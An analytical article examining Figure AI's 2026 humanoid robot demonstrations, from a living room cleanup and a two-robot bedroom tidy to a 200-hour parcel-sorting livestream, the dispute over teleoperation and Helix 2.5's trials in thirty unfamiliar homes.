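For other toys, the robot tucks the container under one arm. Figure says this frees both hands, but the upper arm has to keep pressing the container against the body, so the hand on that side can't reach as far. Still, bringing the container along saves the robot a lot of walking. The robot in *Pixel* had to sidestep to a basket with its toy.

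At one point the robot side-steps through the gap between the coffee table and the couch while still handling objects. Figure's 2025 walking controller already accepted commands for sideways speed, so the hard part is placing the feet precisely while the arms are busy. A robot that starts to tip sideways would normally take a wider step, but here the table or the couch is in the way. The robot also has to balance on one foot while the other moves, and because a foot is much narrower than it is long, there is less room for error from side to side than from front to back.

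System 0 has no cameras, so System 1 has to choose leg targets that avoid the furniture. A bulky load may hide the robot's feet from its head cameras.

### The pillow and the remote control

The robot tosses a pillow back onto the couch with what Figure calls "a fast, controlled motion". It has to release the pillow at the right moment because System 1 can't correct a throw after the hand lets go, whereas in most of the cleanup it can correct a mistake with its next set of targets.

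Suppose the hand swings upwards at 3 metres a second on an arm 60 centimetres long. The direction of the throw changes by about 1.4 degrees every 5 milliseconds, which is the time between two sets of System 1 targets. If the pillow should leave at 20 degrees above the horizontal but the robot releases it 50 milliseconds late, it leaves at about 34 degrees. Ignoring air resistance, it then travels 85 centimetres instead of 59 before falling back to the height of the hand. A 26-centimetre error would often be acceptable on a couch, but it would ruin a throw into a bin. The fingers also take time to open, so the robot has to send the release command early.

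Benzinga and Folowosele both describe the robot arranging several cushions. Figure's list includes only the throw, so it isn't clear how much arranging the robot did.

Finally, the robot picks up a remote control, turns it within one hand and presses the button that switches off the television. People turn an object this way by holding it with some fingers while moving it with others, then swapping, and the object can slip at every swap. It would be easier to put the remote down and pick it up again at a better angle, or to turn it with the other hand.

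Pressing a button is delicate because a finger pushing on one end of a remote tends to tip it, so the other fingers have to support it from below. The pressing finger also hides the button from the head cameras when accuracy matters most. Many remotes use infrared, and with those the robot also has to keep the remote pointed roughly at the television.

Pressing the remote's power button is probably the most precise action in the video. The screen goes dark, so the result is easy to check, but it doesn't show how the robot found the button. System 2 might have recognized a power symbol, which would help with other remotes. If the robot had trained with this remote, the policy might have learned only where its power button was, and would then fail with a remote that has the button in another corner.

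### What "just by adding new data" means

Figure says that Helix 02 learned these behaviours "just by adding new data", with no new algorithms. By that account, engineers didn't write a controller for handling towels or a separate routine for throwing pillows.

The claim is plausible because Figure went from the kitchen to the living room in 41 days and released a bedroom video 60 days after that, a pace that would be hard to keep up if every room needed new control software. The effort involved is much harder to judge from the dates, since Figure could have started collecting living room data well before January, and a large staff can gather a lot of recordings in six weeks.

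"Adding data" can also involve a lot of engineering. For the 2025 parcel policy, someone had to decide which demonstrations to discard, and presumably someone made similar decisions for the living room.

Figure writes that the system "learns the strategies directly from data". The robot probably learned to free its hands by tucking a bin under its arm from a person who did this in the training recordings, since imitation usually works that way, though the phrase could be read to mean that the robot worked out the strategy itself. Copying the movement at the right moment, with the bin and toys in slightly different places each time, still takes skill. But it gives less reason than inventing the strategy would to expect that the robot could find a good strategy for a chore nobody had shown it.

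### The same architecture or the same weights

The Rundown Robotics reported that the robot used "the same single neural controller" as in the kitchen. Figure itself claims only that the architecture is the same, not that the weights are.

Figure could have trained one copy of a pretrained model on the kitchen and another on the living room, which would give two checkpoints that each do one chore. It could also have continued training the finished kitchen checkpoint on living room data. That tends to damage the older skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because training changes the same weights that the kitchen task depended on, and nothing in the new data penalizes the network for getting worse at dishes. The usual remedy is to train on both sets of data together, which takes more computing power each time a chore is added but can produce one checkpoint that does them all.

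Only the last of these meets the goal described in Figure's post, a single system that does a wide range of everyday work. A robot could switch between checkpoints, but something would have to choose the right one, and a request such as "clear the cups off the coffee table and put them in the dishwasher" combines tasks from two of them.

Figure's wording became more cautious as its robots took on more chores. In 2025, Figure wrote that "the same model" had moved from parcels to laundry. By March 2026 it was "the same general-purpose architecture", and in May, Figure credited "the same underlying approach" for parcels, laundry, the kitchen, the living room and the bedroom. The change may only reflect a different copywriter, but Figure used a separate checkpoint for each chore when it tested Helix 2.5 that September, which would be odd if one checkpoint had already handled several rooms in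 March. The kitchen and the living room therefore probably had separate checkpoints. Figure could have settled the question by filming one robot unloading the dishwasher and then picking up the toys in the next room.

### What Figure left out

The living room post is much shorter than the one that announced Helix 02, and Figure left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the robot's ability:

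- how many takes Figure filmed
- how often the robot completed the whole cleanup
- how many hours of living room data Figure used
- how it gathered that data
- whether the robot had trained in that room
- what instruction the robot received

In January, Figure described its videos as "fully autonomous, not teleoperated" and said the kitchen run involved no resets. Neither claim appears in the March post, but Adcock told Elon Musk on X that the living room run was fully autonomous.

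Even if Figure had filmed the living room in a single take, the video would be weak evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on its first try, so one success can't rule out a rate that low at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten successes in a row would rule out rates below about 74%, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05.

How Figure gathered the data affects what was impressive about the result. If people teleoperated a Figure 03 through the chore, they managed to whip a towel and throw a pillow with remote-controlled hands, and the policy learned from movements the robot could certainly make. If people did the chore themselves while wearing sensors, the data would be cheaper to collect in many homes, but Figure would have had to solve the harder problem of transferring their movements to a robot with a different body.

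The room matters because a policy can learn a layout along with a chore. If every training example came from one living room, the robot could rely on partly memorized routes, and moving the couch might stop it. *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* mentions Figure's living room video and quotes Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots. He said most humanoids either have a remote operator or follow "very specific paths and chores". Matthieu was describing the industry in general, but nothing in Figure's post shows that its robot was an exception. As in the kitchen, the robot was probably working in a room it had trained in.

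Figure later published a success rate that included living rooms, but it was for the newer Helix 2.5. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots in 30 unfamiliar homes completed 56% of trials, which also covered towels and beds.

The missing instruction is a bigger problem here than it was in the kitchen. Unloading a dishwasher has a fairly obvious end point, but tidying depends on where the people in the house think things belong. A robot told only to "tidy the living room" would have to decide that the blocks go in the bin, the remote stays out, and the television should be off. If a person told it to put the blocks in the bin and then turn off the television, that person had made those decisions for it. The training examples may also have all followed the same order, in which case the robot could have repeated the sequence without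 working out what was out of place.

### Mistakes in the press coverage

eWeek's list of the robot's actions is close to Figure's, but other accounts added things that Figure never described. CallSphere's *Figure AI's Helix 02 Robot Just Cleaned a Living Room by Itself* (2026) has the robot operating a vacuum cleaner and a duster. Figure lists neither, and the only cleaning tools it mentions are the spray bottle and the towel. The mistake may have come from Blockchain News, which wrote of "cleaning tools like vacuums or dusters" and which CallSphere lists as a source. Using a vacuum cleaner would have been a different achievement, since the robot would have had to push a heavy object over carpet and manage a hose or a cord.

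Blockchain News also claims that the video showed the robot handling objects with 95% accuracy. Figure gives no accuracy rate, and a video of one cleanup isn't enough to establish one.

Geeky Gadgets says the robot folded blankets and organized books on shelves, but Figure lists neither task. The article also mixes in the pill, syringe and bottle-cap tests from January, and wrongly describes System 0 as the unified system that runs the whole robot.

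Folowosele made a more consequential mistake when he wrote that Figure claims the robot can work out new tasks it wasn't trained for. In the living room post, Figure says almost the opposite, that Helix 02 learned the new task because the company added data for it. A buyer who believed Folowosele would expect to bring the robot home and ask it for anything, but Figure's method requires someone to collect examples of each chore first. Folowosele did usefully point out that Figure had not claimed the robot was ready to ship, which more excited accounts missed.

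### Two robots in a bedroom

On 8 May 2026 Figure released a video of two robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. According to Figure, they open doors, hang up clothes, close a book, put headphones on a stand, take out the trash, push a chair under a desk and make the bed together.

Several of these actions use the legs more than any action Figure listed for the living room. To use the trash can, a robot balances on one leg while it presses the pedal with the other foot and drops the trash in. To move the office chair, it grips the chair with both hands and pushes with its whole body. The door has a lever handle and opens towards the robot, which has to keep its balance and reposition itself as the door swings.

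Making the bed is the main novelty, because two robots pulling on a comforter affect each other through the cloth. If one robot pulls its side 10 centimetres too far, the other robot's edge slides away and the cloth tugs on its arms, which disturbs its balance. Two of Figure's robots had put away groceries together in February 2025, but passing a bag of cookies from one robot to the other is easier than handling a large piece of cloth together.

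Figure says that both robots ran a single learned policy, with no shared planner and no messages between them. Each robot used its own cameras to infer what the other was about to do. According to *Figure AI's robots can make a bed faster than you* (2026), Corey Lynch, Figure's director of AI, wrote on X that the robots coordinated visually, for example through head nods. Since a nod is also a message, Figure's claim probably means that the robots' computers exchanged no data. The company said the result was, to its knowledge, the first of its kind for a single network controlling several walking humanoids from camera images.

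Lynch also said that the video ran at normal speed and that nobody teleoperated the robots. Because the post also gives the running time, the pace of the bedroom cleanup is much clearer than that of the living room cleanup. Figure still published no success rate, number of takes or hours of data.

Reporters made mistakes about this video too. De Boer's *Two Humanoid Robots Clean a Bedroom* credits the robots with 61 coordinated actions, but that is Figure's count for the January kitchen run. *Figure AI's robots can make a bed faster than you* says one robot closes a laptop, but Figure describes the object as a book.

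It is not entirely clear from the video how much the robots relied on watching each other. If both had learned the same two-minute routine and started together, they could have reached the bed and lifted the comforter at about the same time while paying very little attention to each other. Figure could have tested this by holding one robot back for ten seconds to see whether the other waited for it before lifting the comforter, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

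## Whether a person was steering the robot (March to May 2026)

The influencer Sawyer Merritt shared Figure's living room video on X the day it came out, and Elon Musk replied, "Autonomously or remotely operated?" Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, answered, "Fully autonomous," which Benzinga reported as a denial that anyone had controlled the robot remotely.

Musk runs Tesla, whose humanoid robot Optimus competes with Figure 03, so he had a commercial interest in raising the doubt. The question was still reasonable, because Figure's post didn't address it and several earlier robot demonstrations had relied on people more than audiences realized.

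### People behind earlier robots

Some of those demonstrations were Tesla's own. When the company first presented Optimus in 2021, a dancer in a skin-tight suit appeared on stage dressed as the robot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can 'raise the roof.'* (2022). Hardly anyone could have mistaken that stunt for a working machine.

Tesla's robotaxi event in October 2024 was more misleading. Optimus robots served drinks, posed for photos and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla hadn't advertised. A guest could find out by asking, since a voice from one robot said, "Today, I'm assisted by a human."

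In December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked some water bottles off a table while handing them out at a Tesla event in Miami. It then raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. Many people online thought it was copying a remote operator who was taking off a virtual-reality headset. In this kind of teleoperation, the robot copies the operator's arm movements, so it would make the same gesture if the operator took off the headset without disconnecting first.

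Tesla didn't respond when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked about the fall, and nobody outside the company knows what happened. The robot could also have learned the gesture in training. Tesla has trained its robots with workers in headsets and motion-capture suits, and a policy trained on those recordings could learn the gesture if nobody had trimmed it from the end of a session. An operator seems more likely in Tesla's case, given the 2024 event, but the gesture alone isn't enough to prove it.

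### The dispute over Figure's work at BMW

No one had caught Figure passing off a teleoperated robot as autonomous. But Adcock gave Musk no evidence beyond his own assurance, and a year earlier a reporter had questioned how far to trust his word.

In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, compared this with the account of BMW spokesperson Steve Wilson, who said that only one Figure robot worked in the South Carolina plant at any given time. Until sometime in March, it practised outside production hours, picking up metal parts and placing them on a fixture for other robots to weld. It then started doing the same job during live production.

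Wilson wouldn't say whether BMW had several robots taking turns, so "fleet" may have been defensible. "End-to-end operations" is much harder to defend, because one robot was practising one step of car assembly. BMW Group (2024) had called the work "an early test operation" the previous September.

Figure didn't answer Del Rey's questions before the article came out. Afterwards, Adcock condemned the article's "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and said Figure's lawyers would pursue every available remedy, including defamation claims. No lawsuit has become public.

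The deployment did become substantial. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's Figure 02 robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time, on ten-hour weekday shifts. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* confirms for BMW that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars.

These totals give a rough estimate of the robot's pace. The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or about one per car. Over 1,250 hours, that is an average of one cycle every 150 seconds, while the job required one every 84. The robot may have been slow or spent much of its shift waiting for the line. Figure doesn't give the actual cycle time.

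Figure also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with zero interventions (times when a person had to pause or reset the robot) per shift. It published neither result. The post mentions "every intervention logged", so there were presumably some.

Figure 03 has since gone to the same plant to sort parts into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the robot stepping while handling parts and then pulling the heavy trolley, but gives no speed or error rate.

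Del Rey's article was about the scale of the work and didn't accuse Figure of secretly controlling the robot. It is mainly a reason to read Adcock's statements narrowly, because in February 2025 he described a real but modest project as though it were much larger. The phrase "fully autonomous" also leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

### Three claims that "autonomous" can suggest

Adcock claimed only that nobody controlled the robot during the run. A viewer might instead take his answer to mean that nobody used teleoperation to gather its training data, or that the robot could usually do what the video showed. Each of these three claims needs different evidence.

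Uncut footage does little to show that nobody was controlling the robot, since an operator can easily work for two minutes without a break. Unannounced changes to the room don't help much either. If someone moved the couch just before filming, a robot replaying memorized movements might walk into it, but an operator would steer around it and would probably handle such surprises better than the policy.

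Timestamped logs would be more useful because they could show where every command to the robot came from. They could also reveal a brief intervention that no viewer would notice, such as an operator freeing a stuck hand and returning control to the policy. But anyone who doubts Figure's word has little reason to trust logs that Figure supplies, so an outside engineer would need to record them during the run.

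A simpler test would be for outside observers to run the robot in a room shielded from radio signals. Teleoperation would fail there immediately, but Helix 02 should work just as well if it runs entirely on the robot's own computers. This test would be close to conclusive, and it wouldn't require Figure to reveal anything about its software. Searching the building for an operator wouldn't be enough, because the operator could be in another city.

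How people gathered the training data is a separate question, and an observer would have to inspect the recordings to answer it, because watching the finished robot wouldn't be enough. Figure probably did use teleoperation for this. Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel* lists teleoperated demonstrations among the company's sources of training data, along with large video datasets and records of its robots at work. Adcock's answer to Musk is consistent with this.

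To show that the living room run was typical, Figure would have to set the number of attempts in advance and publish every result. Uncut footage shows a single attempt, but Figure could still have picked the best of many. A live broadcast prevents this if the company announces it beforehand.

Figure had moved some way in this direction in 2025. When reporters at a Bloomberg conference that June asked Adcock why he hadn't brought a robot, as two competitors had, he called such events "a huge waste of time". Longport reported that days later Figure released an unedited 60-minute video of a robot sorting parcels. An hour of footage is far more informative than two minutes, though Figure still selected what to release.

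### An eight-hour shift that lasted 200 hours

The live broadcast in May 2026 followed a challenge from Scott Walter, who co-founded the simulation company Deneb Robotics in 1985. Walter argued that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could work a full eight-hour shift at human speed without intervention. According to RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026), Adcock replied, "We already do this every day at Figure." When pressed to prove it, he promised a livestream the next day.

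The stream began on 13 May. A Figure 03 running Helix 02 stood at a conveyor, found the barcode on each small parcel, and picked the parcel up and put it down with the barcode facing down. Other robots waited on chargers behind it. By Adcock's count, the eight hours passed without a failure, and Figure kept the stream going. *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* (heise online) gives the final total as 249,560 parcels in 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

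Reporters published running totals, and The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) collected several of them. Dividing the time by the number of parcels gives the average time per parcel.

| Time since the start | Parcels | Average time per parcel |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 hours | 33,137 | 2.8 seconds |
| About 50 hours | Close to 60,000 | 3.0 seconds |
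| 72 hours | 88,000 | 2.9 seconds |
| 81 hours | 101,391 | 2.9 seconds |
| 200 hours | 249,560 | 2.9 seconds |

The pace barely changed, and these averages include the time lost when one robot replaced another. Each battery lasted about four hours, so there must have been around 50 replacements. A robot with a low battery signalled for another to take over, then walked to a wireless charger. More than three robots probably took part, although heise online counts only three, which viewers named Bob, Jim and Rose. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, counts four, and by the fifth day The Rundown Robotics was also listing Frank and Gary.

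Figure also had one of its interns compete against a robot over a ten-hour shift. The intern won by 1.5%, sorting 12,924 parcels to the robot's 12,732. Adcock said that no human would ever win again.

### What counted as a failure

Adcock reported no failures in the 200 hours, but viewers saw mistakes. heise online says a robot dropped one parcel on the floor and another parcel ended up in the wrong position on the belt. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, roboticist Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, noticed barcodes facing the wrong way and a parcel knocked off the conveyor. She was impressed by how long the robots ran but thought they looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for a logistics centre.

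So Adcock must have used "failure" to mean something that stopped the work, and even then the definition was generous. Glitchwire (2026) quotes him saying that Helix resets itself if the robot gets stuck or meets a situation too unlike its training data. If the robot develops a hardware or software fault, it walks off for maintenance and another takes its place. It isn't clear whether he would have counted that as a failure.

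Taken at face value, 200 hours without a stoppage is good evidence that the system as a whole is durable. If stoppages happened at random once every 67 hours on average, the chance of going 200 hours without one would be about 5%. But the system was a group of robots with spares standing by, and a household would normally have only one robot.

Figure published no overall rate of misplaced parcels, which would have been more informative than the number of failures. The closest available number is Adcock's goal of 90% success in turning parcels for barcode scanning, reported in The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Even at that rate, the robots would have placed about 25,000 of the 249,560 parcels facing the wrong way.

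That goal is surprisingly low, because in 2025 Figure reported that its parcel robot turned about 94% of labels correctly. The two measurements may not be comparable, since the parcels or the scoring could have changed. Figure may also have given up some accuracy for speed, since the robots on the livestream worked about 40% faster than the 2025 robot, which needed at least four seconds per parcel.

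The parcel count also includes repeats, because the conveyor was a large loop, as the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship pointed out. If the belt held 500 parcels, for example, the robots handled each one about 500 times. The stream therefore tested endurance more than the ability to handle varied parcels. A warehouse would constantly receive new shapes and materials, and a misplaced parcel would cause problems further down the line instead of returning to the robots.

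Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Figure's competitor Agility Robotics, was unimpressed for a different reason. "Congratulations. We did that two years ago," he said, referring to the work Agility's Digit robots do for paying customers such as Amazon and GXO. His comparison is fair for commercial use, but Agility hadn't broadcast a run like this one.

### The hand near the head

The livestream revived suspicions of teleoperation almost immediately. When a robot seemed to touch its head, some viewers concluded, as others had in Miami, that an operator was adjusting a headset.

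Adcock told Bloomberg that there was "absolutely no teleoperation" and that Helix 02 was running entirely on the robots' own computers. He said the gesture came from the policy, which lifts the left hand out of the way when the robot turns left to reach for parcels, and that viewers would see this "every single time".

Anyone watching could check that explanation, so it is better than a bare denial. A movement that accompanies every left turn looks much more like something the policy learned than like a person adjusting a headset, which happens occasionally and at irregular moments. The policy could have learned the habit from a teleoperator in the training recordings, but that would not show that a person controlled the robot during the livestream.

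TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* also rejected the headset theory, partly on the grounds that Figure "has no reason to lie". That is a poor argument, because the company has an obvious reason to exaggerate when its valuation rests largely on the promise that its robots can work by themselves.

The robot's speed is a better argument against teleoperation. It took 2.83 seconds per parcel in the contest, compared with 2.79 for an intern working bare-handed. Teleoperators are usually slower than that because they work through a robot's hands with a limited sense of touch. In Figure's parcel work in 2025, the policy became faster than the people who had taught it. To fake the livestream, Figure would have needed operators working in shifts for eight days who could nearly match bare-handed speed through a robot.

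Occasional help from a person is much harder to rule out. An operator who took over for ten seconds every hour would hardly affect the average, and on video a remote reset could look exactly like an automatic one. Viewers also couldn't see what happened off camera. Figure has denied all remote involvement, but it hasn't published logs or described any outside check.

### From a conveyor to a couch

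The livestream makes Adcock's answer to Musk more believable. It showed Figure 03 and Helix 02, the same robot and control system as in the living room, working for days at a speed that would be very hard to reach by teleoperation. So Figure had the technology to run a policy without an operator.

The living room run was probably autonomous in the sense Adcock meant, and Figure's later behaviour also supports this. When Figure tested a newer version of Helix in 30 unfamiliar homes, it reported that the robots failed in 44% of trials. A company that used hidden operators to make its robots look good would probably have arranged a better result.

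The stream is much weaker evidence that the living room run was typical. In sorting parcels, the robot repeats one action that takes about three seconds, and it hardly has to walk except to reach its charger. Every repetition starts from nearly the same position, so a mistake with one parcel seldom affects the next. In the living room, the robot had to handle a towel, a bin, a pillow and a remote control while moving between pieces of furniture, and an early mistake could spoil later steps. For example, if it had dropped the towel behind the couch, it couldn't have wiped the table.

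Sorting parcels also gives a robot more practice than tidying a living room. At the livestream's pace, a robot handles more than 1,200 parcels an hour, so within an hour Figure can discover a mistake that happens once in a thousand parcels and collect data to correct it. If a living room cleanup takes two minutes and a person needs another three to scatter the toys again, the robot gets 12 attempts an hour. A mistake that happens once in a thousand cleanups would take about 83 hours to appear, and the robot might make different mistakes in a different room.

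## Whether the skill carries to homes the robot has not seen (September to November 2026)

When Figure released Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, on 17 September 2026, it disclosed that Helix 02's long demonstrations had relied on data from the places where the robot would work. 华尔街见闻 gives the dishwasher task and the 200-hour parcel run as examples. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 极客公园, says Figure therefore often had to collect new data before the robot could work somewhere else.

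The living room isn't among those examples, but Figure released that video between the other two and used the same system, so the robot had very probably trained in that room too.

A familiar layout would have helped the robot find its way between the couch and the coffee table. But the toys probably moved between recordings, and a towel lands differently each time, so the robot still needed its cameras and fingertips to handle them. The video is better evidence of what Figure 03 can do with its hands and body than of how it would perform in an unfamiliar home.

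The disclosure also makes it less impressive that Figure can teach a chore "just by adding new data". A warehouse robot can repeat one job thousands of times in the place where it trained, which spreads the cost of collecting the data. But if a home robot needed 20 hours of demonstrations to learn to tidy each living room, serving 1,000 customers would take 20,000 hours of demonstrations, 40 times as much data as Figure used for the whole of the first Helix, and someone would have to record them in every customer's home.

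According to *RDT2* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose robot model, most robot systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware they trained with. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops models for robots, calls generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity, in its post *π0.5* (2025).

### Recordings of people instead of robots

Figure's solution was to train the robot mainly on recordings of people doing chores at home. Filming them doesn't require a robot or a teleoperator, so Figure can collect recordings from far more homes than it could send robots to.

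Figure started Project Go-Big in September 2025. To collect video faster, it partnered with Brookfield, a company that owns more than 100,000 homes. The version of Helix that could walk to a fridge on request had learned to navigate from people's videos alone, without any robot data.

Walking is an easy skill to learn this way. As a person crosses a room, the shifting view from a camera on their head reveals their speed and direction, and Figure's walking commands contained little else at the time. To fold a towel, the robot also needs finger positions, which the person's hand often hides, and forces, which a camera can't measure directly.

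Human hands also look and move differently from a robot's, which Physical Intelligence calls a domain gap. It says that researchers have usually had to correct for this manually, for example by masking out parts of the image or using a generative model to replace the human hands with robot hands. Another option is to build robots that move more like people, as Figure does. A five-fingered hand can roughly copy a person's grip on a towel, which a two-fingered gripper can't. But Figure 03's cameras and fingers still don't exactly match a person's eyes and fingers.

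Shortly before releasing Helix 2.5, Figure announced Index, a much larger collection of human recordings. In *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet*, Koetsier describes it as a gig-work marketplace where people around the world film themselves doing chores, often with body cameras and sensors. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company spent four months building the system before announcing it. In that time, people downloaded the app 264,000 times and uploaded more than 16 million videos, for which Figure paid them $15 million, a little under a dollar per video.

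Users were uploading 30 minutes of footage every second. With about 44,000 people using the app each week, that comes to nearly seven hours per person per week, which is plausible for paid part-time work. A week later Figure put the rate at 35 minutes a second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, Index collects 500 hours of footage, as much as Figure used to train the first Helix, in about 14 minutes. This comparison overstates the value of Index's footage, because the 500 hours came from robots and Figure had already selected them, while some of the uploads are presumably useless.

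### Starting from random weights

Helix 02 had started from a pretrained vision-language model. For Helix 2.5, Figure started from random weights, which contain no learned information, and pretrained the network on Index alone. Before it was trained on a particular chore, the model had therefore learned about towels and couches only from recordings of people.

This makes the experiment easier to interpret, because knowledge from the internet can't explain the results. But it may also make Helix 2.5 worse than Helix 02 at following unusual requests. A vision-language model has learned the names of thousands of objects that rarely appear in videos of chores. A robot can put every toy in a basket without knowing what any of them is called, but it needs to know what "the book about birds" refers to if it is asked to fetch it. The chores Figure chose for its test couldn't show whether Helix 2.5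 is worse at such requests.

After pretraining, Figure trained the model separately for each of three chores, using task-specific data from other places, so the test was zero-shot only for the homes and objects. Adcock (2026) announced on X that the robots were "doing tasks without any new training", which is true if "new" means after they arrived at the house. A reader who didn't know about the earlier training could easily think that a robot had worked out by itself how to make a bed. In *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, Fox (2026) more carefully describes humanoids that can generalize "learned skills".

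### The test in thirty rented homes

Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and took its robots there to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. It ran 140 trials of each chore with Helix 2.5, an average of about 4.7 per home. It then ran another 420 trials with a comparison policy that had the same architecture and task-specific data but no pretraining on Index.

The robots used the couches and beds already in the homes, and folded towels on whatever surface was available. Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. It used an AI model to check that none of these objects appeared in the task-specific data, and people then reviewed the results. As PyTorchKR describes it, the check didn't cover Index. Index has millions of videos from people's homes, so it could easily contain some of the same toys.

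Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor, couch and tables, put the towels down without controlling how they creased, or messed up the bed. The robot then had to meet these conditions:

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel |
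| Making the bed | Both pillows and both corners of the comforter in the top third of the bed, with the comforter spread flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the comforter |

Figure gave no partial credit in the headline success rates. If a person had to intervene for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Figure used one checkpoint per chore in all 30 homes and didn't use results from the test to choose it. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the people scoring a trial didn't know which policy was running.

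Figure's rules are good because they forbid inflating the results by picking the best of several checkpoints after seeing the scores, or by quietly leaving out trials in which someone had to grab the robot. The time limits are more generous. With 14 toys, the robot had up to 14 minutes, and in one of Figure's videos it needed about a minute and a half.

智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes how the robot in that video searches the room and puts the toys one by one into a basket that a person handed it. It misses its first grasp at the last toy, tries again from another angle and succeeds, then puts the basket in a corner of the living room. In another video, the robot opens out each of four towels, folds it and smooths it several times. It makes almost no mistakes but takes more than five minutes.

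When a fold or a grasp went wrong, the robot sometimes backed away and changed its stance, or walked round to the far side of the bed and continued from there. Figure considers this ability to recover an important benefit of pretraining on Index. People constantly adjust like this when they make a bed, so Index probably contains many examples, while a teleoperator's demonstrations might contain few, especially if the company discards the clumsy ones.

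Adcock posted about four hours of footage from the homes, far more than Figure released from the living room in March. The footage can't include every trial, because the 87 towel trials Helix 2.5 completed would alone last more than seven hours at five minutes each. Viewers can see how the robot works in many different rooms, but they can't tally the results themselves.

### What the robots managed

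Helix 2.5 completed 237 of its 420 trials. PyTorchKR gives the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The text of Figure's post gives the overall success rate without pretraining as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. Most reporters repeated the 9%, while IT之家's *人形机器人可"自主做家务"，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) used 8%. 爱范儿 reports that pretraining raised the success rate by 522%, which follows from 9% and 56%, but the raw counts give 577%. The mistake was probably careless, since it makes Figure's result look slightly worse.

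With 420 trials, chance could easily move the overall rate by about 5 percentage points in either direction, and the rate for toys by about 8. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than that, because several trials took place in each home and a difficult room would have affected all the trials in that home. Even so, chance can't explain a jump from 8% to 56%. 极客公园 also reports that the robot succeeded at least once in every home, so the successes didn't all come from a few easy homes.

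It is less clear how much the recordings of people in particular contributed. The comparison policy started from random weights and learned only from the task-specific data, which is a poor start for a large network. Few companies would build a household robot that way. A more demanding comparison would have included a policy that started from a vision-language model, as Helix 02 did, and then learned from the same task-specific data. Index would look like a modest improvement on the usual method if that policy had reached 45%, but essential if it had reached only 15%.

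Figure does address another possible objection, that Index might be full of people folding towels. It says that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. But 1.90% of a single day's uploads to Index is about 960 hours, nearly twice the data that Figure used to train the first Helix, so Helix 2.5 may well have learned from a great many hours of people folding towels.

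### From one toy to fourteen

As in the January kitchen run, a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a whole chore. Suppose there are 14 toys and the robot has the same independent chance, p, of putting away each one. Its chance of putting them all away is p^14. If that is 0.40, p is 0.40^(1/14), or about 0.94, so a robot that clears the room 40% of the time would put away about 94% of the toys on average.

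To clear the room 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed with about 99.93% of the toys, up from 94% now. It would have to fail with only one toy in 1,400 instead of roughly one in 16, which means eliminating almost 99% of its remaining mistakes.

The same calculation changes how the chores rank by difficulty. A 62% success rate with four towels works out to about 89% per towel. Toys had the lowest success rate of the three chores because there were so many of them, but each toy was easier for the robot than each towel. With only four toys and the same success rate per toy, the robot would have succeeded about 77% of the time.

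The effect of Index also looks less dramatic when measured per toy than the eightfold increase in the success rate. Without pretraining, a 5% success rate means that the robot put away about 81% of the toys. Pretraining raised that to 94%, which is still a large improvement because it cut the failures per toy by about two-thirds.

All this assumes that the robot's success with one toy is independent of its success with the others, which isn't true in real homes. A toy might roll under a couch where the robot can't reach it, or a dark rug might hide several at once. At the extreme, a robot that never fails with ordinary toys would score 40% if 60% of trials included a toy it couldn't handle. Figure would then need to teach it to reach under couches, whereas a robot that drops toys at random needs a better grip. Results for each home and each toy would help distinguish these cases.

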